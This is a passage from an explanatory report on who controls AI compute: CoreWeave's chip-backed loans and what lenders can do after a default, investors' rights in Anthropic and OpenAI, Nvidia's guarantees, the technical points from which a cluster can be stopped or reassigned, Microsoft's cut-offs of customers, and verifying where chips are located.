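The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a CoreWeave subsidiary that owns the chips and holds two customer contracts. CoreWeave runs the machines for it under a management agreement. The subsidiary could borrow up to 71.42% of its capital spending, plus fees. It pays interest at 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans, and must repay the loan in full by November 2031, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

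The collateral is nearly everything the subsidiary owns, including the chips, the customer contracts and the bank accounts. The lenders also have a claim on all of the subsidiary's shares. Where share certificates exist, the lenders' agent holds signed transfer forms with the date left blank. CoreWeave itself guarantees the loan.

Customers' payments go into an account, and the subsidiary must spend the money in a fixed order. It first pays running costs such as electricity and insurance, then the agents' fees, interest, principal, a cash reserve and, last, CoreWeave's fee for managing the chips. CoreWeave can take out what is left only if there is no default.

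The subsidiary must also pass two financial tests. Over any three months, customers' payments minus running costs must be at least 1.35 times the loan payments. The cash reserve must cover the next three months' interest and one month's principal.

### How much CoreWeave owes

CoreWeave had seven of these loans at the end of September 2026. The balances come from *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

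| Loan | Owed at 30 June 2026 | Owed at 30 September 2026 | Does CoreWeave itself guarantee it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDTL 1.0 | $1.30 billion | $1.14 billion | Yes |
| DDTL 2.0 | $3.19 billion | $2.80 billion | Yes |
| DDTL 2.1 | $3.00 billion | $2.49 billion | Yes |
| DDTL 3.0 | $2.22 billion | $2.32 billion | For one of two borrowers |
| DDTL 4.0 | $2.84 billion | $4.58 billion | No |
| DDTL 5.0 | $1.10 billion | $2.75 billion | Yes |
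| DDTL 5.5 | None | $1.56 billion | Yes |
| Total | $13.6 billion | $17.6 billion | |

These loans make up a little over a third of CoreWeave's debt. The company owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and the third-quarter changes that Cape Fear Advisors lists bring the total to roughly $48 billion. Much of the other debt is bonds, whose holders have no claim on particular chips.

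The interest rate depends heavily on the customer. DDTL 4.0, which can grow to $8.5 billion, was the first chip-backed loan with an investment-grade rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on it. Its rate is only 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, although CoreWeave doesn't guarantee the loan. The lenders are relying on Meta, whose contracts behind the loan are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). However, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, points out that CoreWeave's published contracts require a customer to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. Meta's credit therefore doesn't protect the lenders if CoreWeave can't keep the machines working.

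DDTL 5.5 is riskier and charges interest at 5.5 percentage points above SOFR. It runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average only about three, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). When those contracts end, CoreWeave can renew them or rent the chips to someone else. For the last two years of the loan, the lenders may depend on customers that CoreWeave has not yet found.

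### What happens after a default

A breach of the DDTL 5.0 agreement usually has to continue for some time before the lenders can act on it.

| What goes wrong | Time to fix it |
| --- | --- |
| The subsidiary misses a monthly principal payment | 30 days, using new money from its owner |
| It misses an interest payment | 3 business days |
| Its income falls below 1.35 times its loan payments | Until 15 days after its accounts are due |
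| Its cash reserve is too small | 15 business days |
| A customer or data center landlord ends its contract over a breach | None, once the contract's own deadline for fixing the breach has passed |
| The management agreement with CoreWeave ends | 90 days to find a comparable manager |
| The subsidiary files for bankruptcy | None |

**Notice.** The subsidiary must tell the lenders' agent within three business days of learning about a default.

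**Cure or waiver.** CoreWeave can fix a missed principal payment or low income by putting more money into the subsidiary. Until the deadline for doing so passes, the lenders can't demand early repayment or seize collateral because of that breach. For low income, the deadline is about 75 days after the quarter ends, or later for the last quarter of the year. CoreWeave can use this right without limit at first, and later in up to three months out of any four, so it can keep a weak deal going for a long time if it has the money. The lenders can also waive a breach, usually in exchange for a fee or stricter terms.

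**Control of cash.** The lenders can restrict cash before a default. If a customer or the subsidiary gains the right to end a customer contract because of a serious breach, money left after the loan payments goes into a locked account. Payment of CoreWeave's management fee is delayed. After a default, the lenders' agent can take over the accounts. Under the agreement, money then goes first to the agents and to the lenders' fees, interest and principal. This list doesn't include electricity or staff, so lenders that want to keep the cluster running would have to arrange to pay for them, perhaps as an enforcement cost.

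Lenders can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, which is called acceleration. An individual lender normally can't do this, because the agent acts on the instructions of a required share of the lenders. Acceleration also lets the lenders call on CoreWeave's guarantee, though by then CoreWeave may not have the money.

The lenders could replace the manager with another neocloud or a hyperscaler, but the new manager would need access to the building. The subsidiary had 120 days after closing to ask its landlords for letters giving the lenders access to the servers, or for step-in rights where CoreWeave still held the lease. The agreement required it only to try, so the lenders may not have these rights at every site.

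**Sale.** The lenders can sell the chips, or fill in the share transfer forms and sell the whole subsidiary. A buyer of the subsidiary also gets its customer contracts and any leases, so the cluster can keep earning money. Someone who buys only the chips gets used equipment, which they have to move unless they can make a deal with the landlord.

### How bankruptcy changes this

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay stops its creditors from seizing its property. The DDTL 5.0 loan would become due immediately if the subsidiary filed, but the lenders would need the court's permission to take the chips. The court can lift the stay, for example if the subsidiary can't protect the lenders against the chips' loss of value.

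A bankrupt company can also choose which contracts to keep, with the court's approval. To keep one, it normally has to make up missed payments and show that it can meet its future obligations under the contract. If it rejects a contract, the other side gets a claim for damages, for which it may receive only a fraction of its loss.

If the subsidiary went bankrupt during a compute shortage, it could try to reject a low-priced customer contract and rent the chips to someone else for more. The customer would then lose its compute even if it had paid every bill. If the contract was profitable, the subsidiary would probably keep it, and the customer normally couldn't leave just because of the bankruptcy.

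CoreWeave could also go bankrupt without the subsidiary. To keep the two separate, the agreement requires the subsidiary to have its own accounts and invoices, and at least one independent manager or director approved by the lenders. In deals like this, the subsidiary usually needs that person's vote to file for bankruptcy. The stay in CoreWeave's case would not directly cover the subsidiary's chips, so the lenders might be able to sell them. But CoreWeave's staff would still run the machines, and the court would have a say over the management agreement.

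An AI lab's bankruptcy could be worse for the lenders than CoreWeave's. The lab could reject its take-or-pay contract, leaving the lenders with chips that earn nothing, probably at a time when other customers are scarce.

### Would selling the chips repay the loan?

Suppose a company borrows $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips and repays the loan evenly over five years, while the chips' resale value falls by 35% a year.

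| Years after purchase | Loan still owed | Resale value | Surplus or shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $8.0 billion | $10.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| 1 | $6.4 billion | $6.5 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| 2 | $4.8 billion | $4.2 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| 3 | $3.2 billion | $2.7 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 4 | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion | +$0.2 billion |
| 5 | None | $1.2 billion | +$1.2 billion |

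The chips are worth more than the debt after one year, but not after two or three. Even the surplus after one year is too small to protect the lender if the sale is delayed. If the borrower stopped paying then and a bankruptcy delayed the sale by six months, the chips would be worth about $5.2 billion, while the lender would be owed $6.4 billion plus interest.

The share of the cost that lenders finance makes a large difference. With a loan for 71.42% of the cost, as in DDTL 5.0, the shortfall after two years would be only about $60 million. With 90%, the most that DDTL 4.0 will finance, it would be about $1.2 billion. (CoreWeave has not published its repayment schedules, so its actual loans may shrink faster or more slowly than this.)

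The 35% rate is an assumption, and the available evidence mostly points to a slower fall in the chips' value. Under the DDTL 5.0 agreement, the chips depreciate in equal amounts over six years, which would leave them at $6.7 billion after two years. But this is an accounting rule, and no buyer has to pay that price. In the better of Valor's two resale scenarios, xAI's chips sell for a quarter of their purchase price after five years, a fall of about 24% a year. The chips in the example would still cover the loan if their value fell by up to about 31% a year.

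Compute was also scarce in 2026, which probably supported the price of used chips. Lenders can't count on that scarcity, because a large default is most likely when demand for compute has fallen and other owners are also trying to sell. A buyer would also want a discount for taking so many chips at once. A 35% annual fall in price therefore looks pessimistic for the 2026 market but reasonable for the conditions in which lenders would have to sell.

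Lenders would usually recover more by keeping the cluster running than by selling it. Suppose the operator fails after two years with $4.8 billion still owed, but the customer has three years left on its contract and its payments leave $2.7 billion a year after running costs. At 8% interest, that money would repay the debt in about two years. The lenders would have a strong reason to find a new manager quickly and keep the customer's contract in place.

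### Waivers, and the autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

CoreWeave's lenders have already excused at least one breach. BamSEC's list of the company's filings includes a "Limited Waiver and Second Amendment" to what appears to be its May 2024 loan agreement, now known as DDTL 2.0. CoreWeave's *Third Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2026), dated February 2025, set 2025 deadlines for dealing with foreign entities and completing paperwork on the collateral. These deadlines suggest administrative problems more than a shortage of money.

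Lenders have also tightened terms. A September 2025 amendment to DDTL 2.1 stopped CoreWeave from slowing its repayments when a customer contract shrinks, unless the lenders agree. If a customer negotiates a lower price, CoreWeave has to cover the difference from other sources.

Investors became much more worried about CoreWeave in autumn 2026, as AI shares fell. The yield on bonds it had issued in June rose from 9.675% at issue to about 15% by mid-October, EconoTimes reports. (A bond's yield rises as its price falls.) In November the company ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), even though its quarterly revenue had grown 168% to $3.66 billion.

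Lenders would still finance CoreWeave's chips cheaply if they trusted the customer, but they were much less willing to rely on CoreWeave itself. In late November, banks were preparing a loan of about $4.5 billion, backed by chips and a Meta contract, at a yield of 7% to 7.5%. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) contrasts this with the far higher rate that CoreWeave's own bondholders demand.

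A fall in CoreWeave's share price doesn't breach either financial test in DDTL 5.0, because both depend on the subsidiary's cash. But it makes a default harder to fix, because CoreWeave would have to raise money at a worse price to rescue the subsidiary. CoreWeave also needs money for other things. The principal it had to repay in 2027 rose from $6.18 billion to $10.97 billion in three months. It expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within the next three months, which would help but would reduce what those customers pay later.

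### Could lenders end up controlling compute?

Lenders have some control over who gets the chips even before a default. Under DDTL 5.0, the subsidiary can't sell its AI servers or sell compute outside the two customer contracts. The lenders generally have to approve a change of customer that could seriously harm the deal, but they can't refuse unreasonably, and silence for five business days usually counts as consent. In at least one case, CoreWeave can propose a replacement without their consent if the new customer's credit is as good as the old one's. The lenders care whether the new customer can pay, and they have no say under the agreement over which models it trains.

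After a default, lenders can stop the computing, but this would cut off the income they want. They can also choose who buys the chips. At the price IREN paid, $10 billion would buy enough chips and related equipment to use about 345 megawatts. If the chips were like those at Abilene, they would have the computing power of about 430,000 H100s. That is about a quarter of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so a sale on this scale could significantly strengthen a lab or cloud company.

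US law and any existing customer contract would limit the lenders' control over who uses the chips. The lenders could not sell to a company on the US Entity List, such as Megaspeed, without a US licence. US law also requires a commercially reasonable sale, which would put them under pressure to take the highest offer. If they sold the subsidiary with its customer contract intact, the customer would still decide what runs on the chips until the contract ended. The lenders would have the most influence if the customer had also left, because the buyer could then use the chips as soon as it had power and staff.

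The lenders making this choice can change. Investors can trade the DDTL 5.0 loan, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), so funds that specialise in troubled debt could buy it cheaply before or after a default. CoreWeave can name competitors that may not buy the loan, but that would not by itself stop them from bidding for the chips.

Some lenders are also better placed than an ordinary bank to keep a cluster. Blackstone's credit business was the lead investor in DDTL 4.0, and Blackstone invests in data centers, including the Michigan campus that Oracle leases. Blackstone would still need a company to run the servers, but it could probably find one more easily than a bank could. If offers for the chips were low, it might prefer to keep them and rent them out.

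## Do investors in AI labs and cloud companies control their compute?

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but neither has voting rights. Both could still stop a large part of its computing because they own many of the chips it runs on. The other large technology companies that invest in AI labs are in a similar position. Their power over compute comes mostly from what they sell to the labs, not from their shares.

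### The rights that come with a stake

Investors negotiate different rights, and only some of those rights affect compute.

| Right | What it gives the holder | Possible effect on compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting shares | A say in electing directors | Indirect, since directors choose the managers who allocate compute |
| Nonvoting shares | A share of profits only | None |
| Board seat | A vote on budgets and major contracts | Can oppose a compute contract, but rarely block it alone |
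| Observer seat | A place at board meetings, without a vote | Early knowledge of the lab's plans |
| Veto | Power to block listed decisions | Can block a change of supplier, if that is on the list |
| Information rights | Access to accounts, forecasts or technical data | Helps a supplier plan and bargain |
| Conversion rights | Power to turn a loan or one class of shares into another | None until the holder uses them |

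### Who chooses the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI?

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. All of these are Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one.

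A trust and the founders choose Anthropic's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The other shareholders therefore could not elect a director whom the founders opposed, even if they all voted together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the offering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

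Class N shares generally become voting shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer could vote shares that Amazon can't. But a single buyer of Amazon's whole stake would get only about 8% of the votes on ordinary matters, and none in choosing the trust's directors.

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are also subject to limits. Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if all were converted, but it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%. Amazon could have waived this cap for the share offering and chose not to. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of new shares alongside the offering. If the purchase took Google above an agreed level of ownership, it would receive a note for the excess, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

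Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI in March 2026, but it can't choose the company's board either. Under the structure OpenAI announced in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company at the time, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it gains when the company it oversees rises in value.

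The trust and the foundation could change what the labs use their compute for, but only by replacing directors, who would then have to change the management or its plans. This would take far longer than suspending an account.

### The rights that cloud investors obtained

The best evidence on cloud companies' earlier rights is a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The staff anonymised much of what they published, so it is often unclear which investor had which right. They made no finding on whether anyone broke the law.

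At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. Cloud companies could also see confidential data, and one received a lab's weekly revenue trends.

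Some rights limited how a lab could sell its models. In at least one case, a lab could not release a model through its own service until the model was available on its partner's cloud.

The right most relevant to compute was access to the lab's technology. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could continue the work itself: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". A company with a licence to a lab's models and the chips to run them can keep serving them without the lab's help, even if it owns no shares in the lab. Microsoft still has such a licence.

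Since the FTC study, Microsoft has lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI. Anthropic's publicly reported spending commitments have grown from at least $4 billion to $110 billion at Amazon, and from at least $3 billion to $121.3 billion at Google. The cloud companies' marketplaces brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 but 44% between January and September 2026, and Anthropic warns that these sales let the companies see its pricing and commercial terms.

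The report's effect on policy is less clear. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from part of it in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), and the law firm Troutman considered its significance under the Trump administration uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

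### How circular deals work

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's chips or cloud services. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the second quarter of its 2027 financial year, so those chips would cost it roughly $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia would seem to have bought a $10 billion stake for roughly $2.5 billion.

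Nvidia gets this bargain only if it has no other buyer for the chips. In a shortage, another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, so the stake costs Nvidia $10 billion. The investment then mainly helps one customer get chips that another would have bought. In a glut, the deal creates a sale that would not otherwise have happened, and Nvidia's revenue overstates outside demand.

Cloud companies have made the same kind of deal. One wrote in a document submitted to the FTC that it risked little by building for its partner lab, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the lab ran out of money. At least one company said publicly that it negotiated its investment and the cloud contract separately, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked.

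Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, including Google's latest purchase, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion with them. At least 78% of that spending has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

Nvidia's investments are also small compared with the labs' purchases. Gerut (2026) reports in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* that the company has announced nearly $50 billion of investments in frontier labs. Colette Kress, its finance chief, expected the labs to provide about a quarter of its business in the following financial year, which would be more than $170 billion based on Nvidia's August forecast. Kress rejects the criticism of circular financing, arguing that a lack of compute is what limits the labs' growth. Her argument is plausible while chips are scarce, but if Nvidia's sales fell, its investments and guarantees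 would lose value at the same time.

### Does influence come from the shares or the supply contract?

Microsoft's history with OpenAI suggests that an investor's control over a lab's compute depends more on its contracts than on its shares. In 2024 Microsoft could largely determine where OpenAI got its compute. It lost that power when it gave up its contractual rights. It still owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, but that stake did not let it stop OpenAI from buying compute from Microsoft's competitors.

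From early 2027, SpaceX can take back the chips it provides to Anthropic on 90 days' notice, even though Anthropic does not list it among the suppliers that are also investors. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic, but their contracts do not give them that right.

Owning shares can still help an investor get a supply contract, and it changes the investor's incentives afterwards. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $16 billion, more than the $11 billion a year that Anthropic must pay it on average. Amazon therefore has a strong reason not to cut Anthropic off.

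Google's stake in Anthropic protects Anthropic less against subtler harm, such as late chip deliveries. Google loses only about 13 cents for every dollar that Anthropic loses in value, but it keeps everything that its own Gemini models gain. It could therefore profit from delivering Anthropic's chips late if the delay won Gemini enough customers, though it would also risk losing Anthropic's business.

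An AI lab can also depend heavily on a supplier that has no formal control over it. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products, went to Microsoft, according to figures analysed by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Nvidia's leverage over its customers

Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic's private placement in November 2026, and it has invested in neoclouds including CoreWeave. It has more power through deciding who gets its chips than through these investments. In August Nvidia expected sales to grow by 70% in its next financial year, while demand was growing by 100%. On those figures it could fill about 85% of demand, and the other customers would have to wait. It would be hard to prove that Nvidia favored companies it has invested in, because any large order involves negotiations over price, timing and whether the customer is ready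 to install the chips.

Nvidia also rents computing capacity from its own customers. Its multi-year cloud service agreements came to $26.0 billion in November 2025, up from $12.6 billion, according to Boardroom Alpha. These agreements give neoclouds a creditworthy tenant and let Nvidia decide what runs on the capacity it rents.

Some neoclouds instead get a guarantee from Nvidia, which promises to pay for a minimum part of a data center's capacity and takes a share of the rent above that minimum. The guarantee reassures the banks. Suppose a site earns $1 billion a year when full, and Nvidia guarantees half of that in return for 10% of anything above it. If the site is full, Nvidia receives $50 million. If customers pay only $300 million, Nvidia pays the other $200 million of the guaranteed $500 million. The neocloud's contract with Nvidia would determine whether Nvidia could then use the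 empty machines or rent them out.

The largest guarantee is for OpenAI's leases on a campus in Ohio. Nvidia will guarantee up to $105 billion of them, and OpenAI has promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The plan is to start with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. That would be about 5.3 million H100e if the chips are like those at Abilene, three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI will decide which models run there, but it can't install its own chips or Google's TPUs.

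Nvidia's guarantee takes effect only once the project's financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. Google's backstop for Fluidstack lets Google take over the lease after a default. If Nvidia has a similar right in Ohio, it could end up choosing who uses the campus.

Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, though it had paid nothing on them by 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The guarantees not tied to OpenAI have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion since August. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a higher total, presumably because it also counts other kinds of support, and compares Nvidia to a central bank.

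Nvidia can pressure a neocloud by refusing such support, but it also needs neoclouds as customers. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products in the third quarter while developing chips to replace them. Neoclouds, labs and other buyers spent $47.5 billion and mostly have no competing chips, as Tunguz (2026) points out in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. If Nvidia lets too many neoclouds fail, it will depend more on companies that want to stop buying from it.

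### Which abilities each investor holds

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia get the abilities listed in this table from their chips, contracts and licences, and only the trust and the foundation get theirs from the right to choose directors.

| Party | Decide what runs | Stop it | Give the capacity to someone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Google, in Anthropic | No | Yes, on the machines they run for Anthropic, though normally in breach of contract | Only when the contract ends or allows it |
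| Microsoft, in OpenAI | Only on the servers it uses to sell OpenAI's models itself | Yes, on the machines it runs for OpenAI, though probably in breach of contract | Probably only when the contract ends or allows it |
| Nvidia, in labs and neoclouds | Only on capacity it rents | Its shares and guarantees don't let it stop running jobs, but it can withhold new chips | Chips it has not yet committed to a customer |
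| Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation | Indirectly, by replacing directors | Indirectly, by replacing directors | Indirectly, if the lab's contracts allow it |

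## Who can technically stop, inspect or reassign the chips?

The company that administers the servers can stop an AI lab's work within seconds and give the machines to another customer within hours or days. A utility or landlord can stop the work almost as quickly, but usually only by cutting power to everything on the same circuit. Contracts determine when each of them may lawfully do so.

### The points of control

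Some of these controls are programs or devices that users never see. A job scheduler assigns work to servers. Virtualisation software divides a server into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. A management controller is a small computer inside each server that lets staff restart or erase the server remotely, even when it is off. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and runs hardware.

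| Point of control | Who normally holds it | How fast it acts | Can the holder undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Utility; building manager | At once inside the building; backup power can delay the effect of a utility's cut | Yes, though a large cluster can take hours to restart |
| Cooling | Building manager | Minutes | Yes, if the servers shut down before heat damages them |
| Physical access | Building manager | Minutes to unplug a server, weeks to remove a large cluster | Yes, but reinstalling a cluster is slow |
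| Network | Operator; internet carriers outside the site | Seconds | Yes |
| Administrator accounts | Operator, with the customer managing its own users | Seconds to minutes | Yes, unless the operator deletes the data |
| Job scheduler | Customer on a dedicated cluster, operator on a shared one | Seconds | Yes, from the last saved copy of the work |
| Virtualisation software | Operator | Seconds | A pause, yes; a deletion, only from a backup |
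| Management controllers | Operator | Seconds | A shutdown, yes; an erased disk, only from a backup |
| Firmware and software updates | Chip and server makers write them; the operator installs them | Hours to weeks | Usually, but a faulty update can ruin hardware |

A sudden power cut does limited harm to a training run because labs regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. A lab that saves one every 30 minutes loses at most 30 minutes of work. Most of the damage comes from the time the cluster then spends offline.

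Disconnecting a campus from the internet or blocking an account may not stop the chips. Without an internet connection, the lab can't serve users from that campus, but a training run may continue because the servers exchange data over an internal network. Jobs that an employee has already started may also continue after the employee's login is blocked.

Firmware is unusual because one company's decision can affect chips in many other companies' data centers. Nvidia's recent data center chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but the operator normally decides when to install it. An operator that distrusts an update can choose not to install it, but will then miss any security fixes it contains.

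A company can give the capacity to someone else only if it controls the accounts, the virtualisation software or the management controllers. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe could stop the computing by cutting the power or cooling but could not hand the cluster to a new user, which Oracle presumably could do. OpenAI can use its scheduler to move capacity between its own projects.

### Virtual machines, bare metal and colocation

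A provider's access to its customer's work depends on what it rents out. A customer with a virtual machine uses part of a server that the provider runs. On a dedicated bare-metal cluster, the customer rents whole servers and installs its own operating system, while the provider usually keeps the management controllers. In colocation, the customer brings its own servers and the provider rents out only the facility.

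| | Virtual machine | Bare-metal cluster | Colocated servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest thing the provider can stop | One virtual machine | One server | Usually one rack or circuit |
| Unencrypted data the provider could read | Data in memory and on disk | Mainly data on disk | None, without tampering with the servers |
| Time the provider needs to install a new customer | Minutes | Hours to days | It can't, because the servers belong to the customer |

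Frontier labs mostly rent enough chips to get whole clusters to themselves. This gives them more privacy than virtual machines would, but hardly any more protection against a shutdown. To leave its provider no way of reassigning the chips, a lab has to own or lease the servers and administer them itself, and the data center's landlord could still turn off the power.

### What encryption hides from the provider

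Ordinary encryption protects data on disks and on the network. If only the customer has the key, the provider can't read the data. But a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and the provider's virtualisation software could then read it from the server's memory.

Confidential computing removes most of the provider's ability to inspect customers' data. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the provider's software can't read it. Recent Nvidia data center chips similarly protect data on the GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip).

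The customer still needs to know that it is using such a machine and not an imitation. Remote attestation provides the evidence in four steps:

1. The chipmaker puts a secret signing key in each chip at the factory.
2. When the server starts, the chip records which firmware and software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs that record and sends it to the customer.
4. The customer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates. If the software is what it expected, it releases the key to its data.

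The customer then has to trust the chipmaker more and the cloud company less. The protection is also weaker against someone with physical access to the servers. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that such a person could defeat several of these systems with cheap equipment.

Heim and colleagues found that a provider can probably recognise a large training run from billing records and basic hardware data. Even confidential computing doesn't hide this information.

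Encryption also doesn't keep the machines running. The provider still decides whether a virtual machine gets electricity and processor time, and chipmakers don't design confidential computing to guarantee either. A provider that wants its chips back can shut down the encrypted machine, erase the server and rent it to someone else, but it can't read the lab's model and start using it. That protection is valuable to a lab whose provider also develops AI, but the lab still needs another place to run its model.

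### Customers that Microsoft cut off

In the best-documented cut-offs, Microsoft customers lost email, storage or AI services in 2025. Microsoft could cut off these services through the customers' accounts, without cutting the power.

In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Microsoft's cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians. On 25 September, Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025). Microsoft made the decision itself. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". He said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records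 for the review and had not read the customer's data.

The unit had seven weeks' warning between the Guardian's article and the cut-off. It appears to have moved the intercepted calls out of a Dutch data center within days of the article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. An AI lab would find such a move much harder because it would need many available chips as well as storage for its data.

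Microsoft does not seem to have fully restored the services. In June 2026, it announced stricter checks on security customers, according to Adelson's *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* (2026). In October 2026, its restrictions were reportedly making it harder to authenticate six recordings in a US criminal case (The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*).

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, got its services back much sooner. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara, and the European Union sanctioned the refiner on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft cut off its access to email, other software and its own data. Nayara said that neither US nor Indian law required this, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled. Nayara was exposed to EU sanctions in India, where the EU had no authority over it, because its American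 supplier applied them.

Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him in February 2025, but it is unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled the account and that Khan had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged being in contact with the court during the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. There is no public sign that the account was restored.

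### Checking where chips are

The US government wants to know whether exported chips are still where their buyers said they would be. In the leading technical proposal, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which signs its reply to prove its identity, a process called attestation. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the reply time gives the maximum distance between the chip and the server.

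Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away and can't be in China. Delays on the network can make a chip look further away than it is, but they can't make it look closer. GPS is less suitable because its signals often can't get through a data center's walls and are easier to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

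Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, very little next to the price of the chips.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites second-hand. This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centers apart. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would pass the test.

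A separate US rule covers such rentals. Since November 2026, overseas data centers have needed a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). That would be roughly 760 H100e if the rule uses the standard US measure of chip performance. Regulators need customer records more than chip locations to enforce the rule.

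Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool tracks its customers' chips and monitors their health. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in government audits. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than half as many as the Colossus 1 data center holds. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date or said what will happen to companies that refuse.

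Nvidia also has a more direct way to reassign chips. It can reclaim them from a neocloud whose data center is running late, Faisal writes, citing a report in The Information. This power comes from the terms of sale and doesn't require remote control of the chips.

### The US Chip Security Act

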